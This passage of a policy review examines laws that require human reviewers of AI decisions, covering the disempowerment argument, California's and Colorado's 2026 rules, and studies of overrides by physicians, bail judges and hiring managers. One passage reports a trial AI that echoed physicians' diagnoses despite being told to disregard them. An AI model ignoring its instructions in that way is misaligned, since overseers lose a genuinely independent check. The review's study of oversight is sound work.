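The disempowerment argument supports mandates only if a legal role gives people real influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt this, describing a future in which elections and oversight boards survive, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Sahoo similarly expects representatives to ratify whatever the software recommends. If a parliament can lose its influence while keeping its formal powers, so can a clerk whose review is only a formality.

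Mandating jobs also doesn't fully address the problem that the original argument identifies. According to that argument, a government listens to its workers and soldiers because it can't function without them. A mandate creates that need by law, and a government that finds the law inconvenient can try to repeal it. Mandated jobs don't restore the government's dependence on taxpayers either. If a reviewer adds nothing of value, the employer pays the salary out of what the machines and other workers produce, so any tax on that salary also comes from their output.

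Some required roles do carry power, and one test is what happens when the person refuses. If the law requires two pilots and the pilots won't fly, the plane stays on the ground. If the law required a soldier to authorize each use of force, soldiers could refuse to authorize firing on a crowd. A government that wanted to go ahead would have to break the law or change it first, which takes time and gives opponents some warning. An insurance reviewer who won't sign a denial may protect one patient, but the insurer can give the next file to someone more willing.

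Even when a role gives workers real power, they may not use it for the public. Pilots, for example, can use theirs to win higher pay, which does little to give anyone else a say in how society runs. The influence argument is most convincing for soldiers, police officers, judges and officials who might refuse to act against citizens. Current mandates cover many more roles than these, and those for staffed checkouts and most insurance reviews need some other justification.

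Direct evidence is scarce even for the roles on that list. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but that share could look reassuringly low in a company where executives approve whatever the software suggests. A more informative measure would be how often people in required roles refuse, and whether their refusals stand.

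## A third view: regulate the whole human-machine system

Whether a reviewer's refusal stands depends largely on how an employer or agency has set up the job, including how long the reviewer gets for each case and what they can look at besides the machine's answer. Some legal scholars want the law to regulate these arrangements instead of simply adding or removing a person. They argue that nobody can predict how a person and a machine will perform together from how well each does alone.

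Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) developed this position at length in *Humans in the Loop*. The three law professors argue that lawmakers add people to AI systems carelessly, but as a group they take no side on whether a person or a machine should decide. They disagree about AI. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good and thinks doctors often won't improve it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes.

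### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising, and what machines do better, such as repetitive work. Such lists later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at."

Crootof and colleagues accept that the lists contain some truth. The trap is to assume that pairing a machine that improvises badly with a person who improvises well will combine the strengths of both. The pair also has weaknesses of its own. The person may lack training, the screen may leave out something important, and the handover between them may go wrong.

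Their main example is the self-driving car. Software may follow a highway well but fail to recognize debris. Requiring the car to hand control to the driver when debris appears can fail too, because a driver who hasn't been steering can't take in the scene and react within a second. American safety investigators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash. Liability law can encourage such handovers, because courts tend to blame the person rather than the machine. A better rule would require the car to warn the driver in good time and allow for the driver being tired or distracted.

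Other laws encourage companies to add a person without requiring one. Companies that make software for doctors can avoid a costly regulatory process by leaving a doctor in the loop, whether or not the doctor improves the diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned people from the loop, though they noted that Lobel had proposed one.

### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers who require a person to state the person's purpose. They list nine possible roles:

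- Corrective: catch errors, adjust for unusual situations or counteract bias.
- Resilience: take over or stop the system when it fails.
- Justificatory: give reasons for the decision.
- Dignitary: protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects.
- Accountability: bear the liability or the blame.
- Stand-in: represent human values, or show that someone has responded to a concern.
- Friction: slow the process down.
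- "Warm body": keep a person employed.
- Interface: help users deal with the system.

These roles can conflict. A reviewer meant to slow decisions down is a poor choice for an emergency. One who will take the blame for mistakes may find it safer to agree with the software, which makes them worse at correcting it. The roles also need different tests. A hearing that changes no outcome can still serve a dignitary role, but would look useless in a study of error rates.

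None of the nine roles quite matches the influence motive for mandates. Friction comes closest because it gives people time to object, but it doesn't make a government or employer depend on them.

Crootof and colleagues look to railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for better regulation, because rules in those fields already cover equipment, operators and organizations together. A similar rule for a program that reads scans could require testing doctors and the program as a team, under realistic time pressure, before a hospital uses it. Such rules take more work than a statutory line requiring a physician to review the result, and Crootof and colleagues admit that their recommendations are messy.

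### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar who studies algorithms in government, is more skeptical about human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found three types:

- Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. These rules invite token reviews.
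- Others emphasize discretion, meaning that officials must stay free to depart from the software's advice. That freedom is of little use if they can't tell when the advice is wrong.
- The most demanding require "meaningful" human input, from someone who understands the system and has the authority to change the result. Green doubts that people can reliably do this even with training and explanations, partly because of automation bias.

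Green also argues that these policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about a program by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the program then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how a judge's discretion can help justify a questionable tool. Eric Loomis objected to a sentencing judge's use of a risk score because the company that produced it kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score partly because the judge was free to disregard it, even though Loomis still couldn't check the formula.

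Green would make the institution responsible for the main check, which would take place before it adopts the system. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would let people challenge faults that reviewers can't fix one file at a time, such as a program that measures the wrong thing. But it applies the double standard Lobel objects to, since the agency has to justify only the algorithm. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its officials' error rates alongside the program's. Also, Green's plan is for governments, and a private employer has no electorate to consult.

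### What California and Colorado require

Two states adopted rules in 2026 meant to make private employers' review of automated decisions more than a formality. One is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30.

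An analysis for the California Legislature, written before final passage, listed supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible corroboration. Under that version, an employer couldn't use the system's output against the worker if the employer couldn't corroborate it or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Workers must also receive a written notice that describes the data used and names someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report.

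Under rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on November 19, the state presumes that a system's score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or during that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the system's output also helps.

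The law covers the tool unless the employer rebuts the presumption. If the tool is covered, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days and, if the applicant asks, have a person review the decision without help from AI.

The Colorado law behind these rules takes effect on January 1, 2027. The AI company xAI has challenged it, and Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

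California also has privacy rules, due to start the same day, that cover only decisions made without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

All these rules resemble Green's "meaningful" type, with more detail about what a reviewer needs. They improve on rules that a reviewer could satisfy just by signing off. But Green wants evidence that the review works, and an employer could meet every condition in these rules without measuring whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

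### One dismissal under both laws

In a hypothetical warehouse, software scores workers on how many items they pick per hour and flags anyone below 80% of the target for a month. It flags a woman at 71%, who spent two weeks of that month in an aisle of heavy goods and whose scanner failed on three shifts. In a token review, a manager would see 71% on the screen and click to confirm the dismissal.

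If the employer relies primarily on the score, California's law also requires the reviewer to look for other information. The scanner's repair record or a talk with her supervisor could reveal the mistake. But the bill analysis describes the reviewer's task as compiling information that supports the decision, and a hurried reviewer could stop at an old evaluation that rated her as slow. Other sources may only appear independent. A supervisor who sees the scores every morning may repeat them, and a record of the worker's output could come from the same broken scanner.

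Colorado's published examples concern hiring, but the law probably covers dismissals too. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, law firm Fisher Phillips' guide to the August draft, includes discipline among the decisions covered. Because the manager saw her score, the state would presume that it affected the decision. A manager who had checked the repair record, interviewed the supervisor and kept notes could probably rebut that presumption.

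Without such evidence, the employer could still dismiss her but would owe her an explanation within 30 days and, if she asked, a human review within 45 days of her request. Even if she asked as soon as she got the explanation, she could wait 75 days for an answer, probably without wages, whereas in California the check comes before the dismissal.

The content of the explanation also matters. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed with Colorado's regulators in October 2026, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it. If the notice mentioned only low productivity, she might not think of the scanner. A list of shifts on which she apparently picked nothing would point her to it.

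Suppose the warehouse flags 100 workers a year, 20 of them wrongly. Confirming each flag takes five minutes, which adds up to about eight hours a year, and catches none of the mistakes. A proper investigation takes three hours, so at $50 an hour for a reviewer's time, investigating all 100 flags costs $15,000. If the investigations catch 14 of the 20 mistakes, the employer pays about $1,070 for each wrongful dismissal it avoids, which is less than two weeks' pay for someone earning $20 an hour. If supervisors mostly repeat the scores and the investigations catch only two mistakes, the cost rises to $7,500 per dismissal avoided.

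Investigations can also fail to confirm correct flags. If reviewers found no support for 8 of the 80, the employer would have to keep those workers or gather new evidence against them.

A reviewer is least likely to catch an error in the target itself. If few people over 50 can work at the required speed, honest evaluations and peer reviews will confirm that older workers miss the target, and their dismissals will look well supported. An institutional check like Green's could test the target before anyone lost a job, but neither state's review procedure does this.

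The warehouse could improve the reviews by giving reviewers a mix of files from flagged and unflagged workers, with the scores removed. The reviewers would then have to form their own opinions. This would take more staff time, and neither law appears to require it.

### Too much review, or too little influence

Business groups object mainly to the expense and uncertainty. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties. Crenshaw (2026) wrote the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which asked Colorado to narrow its presumption and noted that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

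Colorado's August draft offered two tests for when an output is too minor to count. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, warned that the stricter test would cover nearly every model output in a credit decision, even if other factors had determined the decision (AFSA, 2026).

Real review also uses up some of the time that employers bought the software to save. Some may stop using the software as a result, which would hurt workers if its assessments were fairer than their supervisors'. SB 947 adds no corroboration requirement when a supervisor fires someone over a personal grudge without using software.

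Colorado's interest in how often reviewers disagree with a system could also mislead. If the system is right 98 times in 100, an ideal reviewer overrules it only twice, and so looks much like someone who approves everything. An employer worried about its legal position might overrule correct outputs to build a record of disagreement.

People who worry about humans losing influence have the opposite objection, that even a well-designed review leaves too much to the software. In the warehouse, the software still decides whose files people review, and its target determines what counts as good work. As supervisors come to rely on the software's scores, their evaluations contain less independent information, so they agree with the scores more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

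Software can also shape what a reviewer sees. Colorado's statute exempts tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. If such a tool summarized the woman's file and left out the scanner faults, even a conscientious reviewer might never ask about them.

This is a small version of the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The reviewer can save this woman's job but can't change how fast people must work. If the workers' union could bargain over the target, its members would have a say in the pace, even if software did all the scoring.

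## When a human reviewer makes a machine's answers worse

A reviewer can raise or lower the accuracy of the software's decisions only by disagreeing with some of them. A manager who clicks to confirm every dismissal, for example, leaves accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer reverses 30 of its 100 wrong answers and 120 of its right ones. That leaves 900 + 30 − 120 = 810 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 81%.

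This reviewer has some ability to spot errors, reversing 30% of the wrong answers and only about 13% of the right ones. But the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so even that lower rate produces more mistaken reversals than corrections. A reviewer who corrected the same 30 errors and reversed only 10 right answers would raise accuracy to 92%.

In general, let p be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. Review raises accuracy when

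$$c(1-p) > fp$$

If a machine is 90% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors will still lower its accuracy by reversing more than 3.3% of its right answers. If the machine improves to 99%, that limit drops to 0.3%, or three right answers in 990. A reviewer who used to improve the machine's answers can therefore start making them worse as the machine improves, even if the reviewer is as good at the job as before.

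On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer improves the machine's accuracy as long as more than half of their overrides are right, even if they are less accurate than the machine overall. Someone who would get only 80% of the cases right alone can still improve on a machine that gets 90% right if they know which cases to leave to it.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They looked for human-AI synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

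People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

In one experiment in the pool, people lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, with help from an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves.

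These experiments support giving an AI system to people who would otherwise work alone. They also suggest that adding a person to a system that already outperforms them will often reduce accuracy.

Most of the experiments predate the leading language models, and many used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Vaccaro and colleagues' supplementary results show losses for 2020 (−0.56) and 2021 (−0.47), but no clear effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023. People may have become better at working with AI, or researchers better at designing the collaboration. But the analysis tested each factor separately, so the later experiments may instead have included more tasks at which people were stronger than the AI.

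About nine in ten of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose among set options or estimate a number. Human-AI combinations performed worse on these tasks (−0.27). They performed better on creation tasks such as writing (+0.19), but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. Most human-role mandates concern decisions, and they tend to prescribe the arrangement that more than 95% of the tested systems used, in which the AI gives its answer and a person decides.

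Most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (0.30, though the estimate is uncertain). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone (−0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. The result is still worrying for mandates, because many reviewers never find out whether they were right. A physician who upholds an insurer's denial, for example, rarely learns whether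 the treatment would have worked.

### Physicians and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

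These physicians consulted the chatbot however they liked instead of checking a finished answer, and more than half used it less than once a month or had never used it regularly. The researchers refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs over several attempts, so some of the gap may come from the physicians' poor prompting rather than poor judgment.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) followed up on that explanation with the same six cases and 70 physicians. A customized GPT-4 analyzed each case, set its conclusions beside the physician's, and listed where the two disagreed and why. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the analysis. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Its lead over the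 assisted physicians wasn't statistically significant, but the graders scored only 30 of its answers, so the trial could have missed a modest difference.

The new workflow closed most of the gap, but the physicians using it did not do measurably better than the AI alone. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they revised their answers.

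The physicians' answers also influenced the AI's, and a second opinion that copies the first is a poor check on it, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Although the AI was instructed to disregard the physicians' answers, its list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when they answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three coauthors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, that AI alone is likely to beat both physicians and physician-AI teams at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in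 health care?* (2026), they rely on Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a stake in the answer. Neal runs Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Much of the essay's other evidence compares AI with unaided physicians, which can't show what a reviewer adds. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

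The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but that preference doesn't settle whether a physician's review makes the model's answers more accurate.

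In two other recent studies, physicians with AI performed about as well as AI alone, but not clearly better. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the data are compatible with physicians who had a live assistant having anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's odds of success. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports average scores of 33.6 for physicians with AI, 33.8 for AI alone and 29.0 for physicians alone, on just five cases.

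A much larger study did find synergy. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because people and machines made different mistakes. But the study combined diagnoses that people and machines had made separately. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgments statistically. It is harder to achieve when one person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it.

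### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether short personal stories were true, which people do about as well as chance. Each participant saw verdicts from a supposed lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

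People sensibly followed the more accurate detector more often. But the higher the detector's confidence in a verdict, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their input either made the machine's results worse or didn't help. Overconfidence explains part of this. People may also hesitate to accuse a stranger of lying, and that reluctance could be much weaker in someone reading an X-ray.

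Experts underuse good advice too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them on one standard measure, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they saw its assessments, because they gave those assessments too little weight.

Automation bias is the opposite failure. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them that the model was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. After checking, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

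If a hospital warns its doctors that the program makes mistakes, they may catch more of its errors but also reverse more of its right answers. Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off in another experiment. When they showed people arguments for both possible answers, accuracy improved on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

### When a person adds something

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of the override arithmetic. It assumes that whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer is final. If the machine is the more accurate partner, the pair then beats both partners if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. If the person is more accurate, the condition is that the machine is right in most of the cases where the person gives way to it.

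They compared this condition with data from seven clinical tasks in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. An override here means a doctor kept their own answer when the AI's was different.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
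| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

On the last three tasks, doctors with AI were more accurate than either doctors or the AI alone, and on all three the doctors alone were already more accurate than the AI. On the tasks where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, doctors with AI were always less accurate than the AI alone. The largest gain came from a small study of seven orthopedists and 12 X-rays, and five of the seven tasks used a simulated AI.

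Campagner and colleagues' counts fit algorithm aversion better than their explanation for the four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. The doctors reading knee scans kept their answer 202 of the 223 times they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 238 of the 284 times they were wrong and the AI was right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what the person and the AI each know. In the model, AI advice improves a person's decisions only if the new information in it is worth more than the harm the person does by misusing it. One common misuse is counting shared evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a blood test gives a result that is four times as likely in people who have it. The chance of disease rises to 50%. An AI that has read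 the same test also reports 50%. A doctor who treats that report as new evidence and applies the factor of four again will estimate the chance at 80%.

The more evidence the person and the AI share, the less the AI's advice adds and the more evidence the person can count twice. If the overlap is large enough, an assisted person is never the best option in the model, because a weak AI makes the person's answers worse and a strong AI does better alone. Even with little overlap, AI alone eventually does better than the assisted person if it keeps improving and people keep misusing its advice in the same way.

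A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information that the machine lacks. The warehouse reviewer who pulls the scanner's repair record learns something that the productivity score leaves out, while a radiologist looking at the same image as the program has less to add. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone, and concluded that the participants had probably succeeded by knowing facts the model lacked. Newer models have more of those facts, so this advantage can shrink.

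### What a mandate's designer can infer

Once a machine is clearly better than people at a task, a rule that shows a person its answer and lets them make the final decision will probably reduce accuracy, unless the person has separate information or gets regular feedback. This weakens the case for such a rule as a way to reduce errors, but not as a way to preserve human influence.

The law could instead divide the cases between AI and people. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and that radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's reading only when they are unsure. In an image-sorting experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a program kept the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy reached 84%, compared with 75% for the program alone and 67% for people alone. But only three of the 106 experiments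 they reviewed divided the work in advance, and in one of those three, people did better alone.

A regulator could also require hospitals and insurers to record overrides and check a sample against what later turned out to be true. Such records would be better evidence than experiments, which are an imperfect guide to how reviewers such as judges and recruiters behave at work. But a small sample wouldn't show much, because even 30 correct overrides out of 50 could be luck. And some decisions can never be checked, as when an insurer refuses a treatment and the patient goes without it.

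Counting all errors equally can also mislead. In the example at the start, the reviewer corrected 30 answers and spoiled 120. If one of the 30 errors would have been more than 91 times as bad as an ordinary error, the review was worth having even though accuracy fell to 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful.

Trials with written cases provide almost no evidence about such disasters. Even if Everett and colleagues had found no dangerous errors in the 30 AI answers they graded, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a trial would need about 3,000 cases without one.

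Written cases also come with the history and test results already collected, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and notice what the patient leaves out. These trials include no attempts to trick the system, and no new diseases or scanner faults arise partway through. Medical Economics notes that language models remain unpredictable under deliberate attack. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that results of this kind "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care." Better evidence is hard to collect while regulation and liability rules are based on human supervision, as the medical reference service epocrates observes they are.

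These gaps don't show that a human reviewer would catch the rare failure. Someone who has approved 1,000 correct answers in a row may be poorly prepared to notice the next wrong one. A hospital could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their queues, as airport security agencies do with screeners when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

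## Overrides measured in courts, hiring and public agencies

When a bail judge overrides a program's recommendation and releases a defendant, court records later show whether the defendant returned for trial. Hiring and child welfare records also show some of what followed an override. These records cover decisions people made in their real jobs, unlike experiments with written cases. But they can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, or how long rejected applicants would have stayed if hired.

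### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem, because only some cases get an outcome, or label. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record, and so the same risk score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or commit a new offense. An algorithm would have released all 100. To judge the algorithm, a researcher needs to know what the other 20 would have done if released, but can't observe this because they were in jail.

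The algorithm's rate depends on how the 20 defendants the judge jailed would have behaved if released. If they had behaved like the 80 who were released, three of them would have offended, and the rate would stay at 15%. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If 10 of them would have offended, the algorithm's rate would be 22%, and the judge's overrides would have prevented a lot of harm.

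*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared an algorithm with the judges who could overrule it, and the result depended on what was assumed about jailed defendants. The algorithm outperformed 98% of the judges if none of those defendants would have offended if released, but it outperformed none of the judges if all of them would have.

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Since each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, researchers can use outcomes among people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants.

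### Bail judges and the algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City data to compare an algorithm's jailing decisions with those of judges. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. The algorithm could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could have done this while reducing racial disparities.

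According to *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits consistently.

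Those gains come from a simulation that compares an algorithm with judges. Angelova and colleagues studied an arrangement closer to a human-role mandate, in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

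A judge might override the algorithm only because they think the city jails too many people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk cutoffs.

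By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 missed court dates and new offenses a year. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

The paper also reports that the city could release everyone and still lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of defendants who offend or miss court would rise by roughly 170 a year on the paper's figures, because more defendants would be free. About 1,950 more people a year would avoid jail, which the paper values at $58 million in earnings and benefits. The extra misconduct would cost less than $2 million, using the paper's deliberately low costs per offense.

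The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so they probably differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less on race. The weaker judges also overreacted when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate then dropped by 5.6 percentage points for a few shifts.

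Judges' skill persisted from the first half of their cases to the second, but the estimates are too noisy to rate judges individually, which makes it hard to let only the good ones override. Of the background traits the researchers checked, only past work in law enforcement predicted performance, and former police officers did worse.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted under five minutes. The study is strong evidence against that kind of review, but a judge who questioned the defendant and heard from a prepared lawyer might do better.

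### Findings that point the other way

Rambachan's 2024 reanalysis of the New York data, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want, was less favorable to algorithms. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's still improved results where the judges made systematic mistakes, but replacing all of their decisions improved results only under some ways of weighing crime against jail. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did worse than the algorithm, because a judge can do worse than an algorithm without making an error that a researcher can prove.

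The only field trial to randomize an algorithm's advice to judges covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that many American courts use. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them. Random assignment made the two groups of defendants comparable, so this result depends less on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues then used the trial to compare the formula alone with the judges alone, and found that the formula did worse. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

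The answer depends partly on the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues built a modern machine-learning model, while most courts use simple formulas. One review of pretrial tools found scores of 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and they find little sign that judges rely on them too much. Judges in Virginia paid less attention to the state's sentencing risk score over time.

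### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After a firm adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the median worker left after 99 days and often spent weeks of that time in paid training.

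Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who quit sooner, and the researchers found no sign that these workers were more productive while they stayed.

In hiring, no one can observe how the applicants who weren't hired would have performed. Hoffman and colleagues avoid guessing by comparing managers who faced similar pools of applicants. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, although they should have made better ones if managers overruled it only when they knew something useful. The main weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers, so a manager looks like one who ignored the test if all the applicants it rated green turned the job down.

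The result doesn't show that firms should ban exceptions. A manager who makes only two a year may choose them well, and a limit could keep the best exceptions while removing most of the bad ones.

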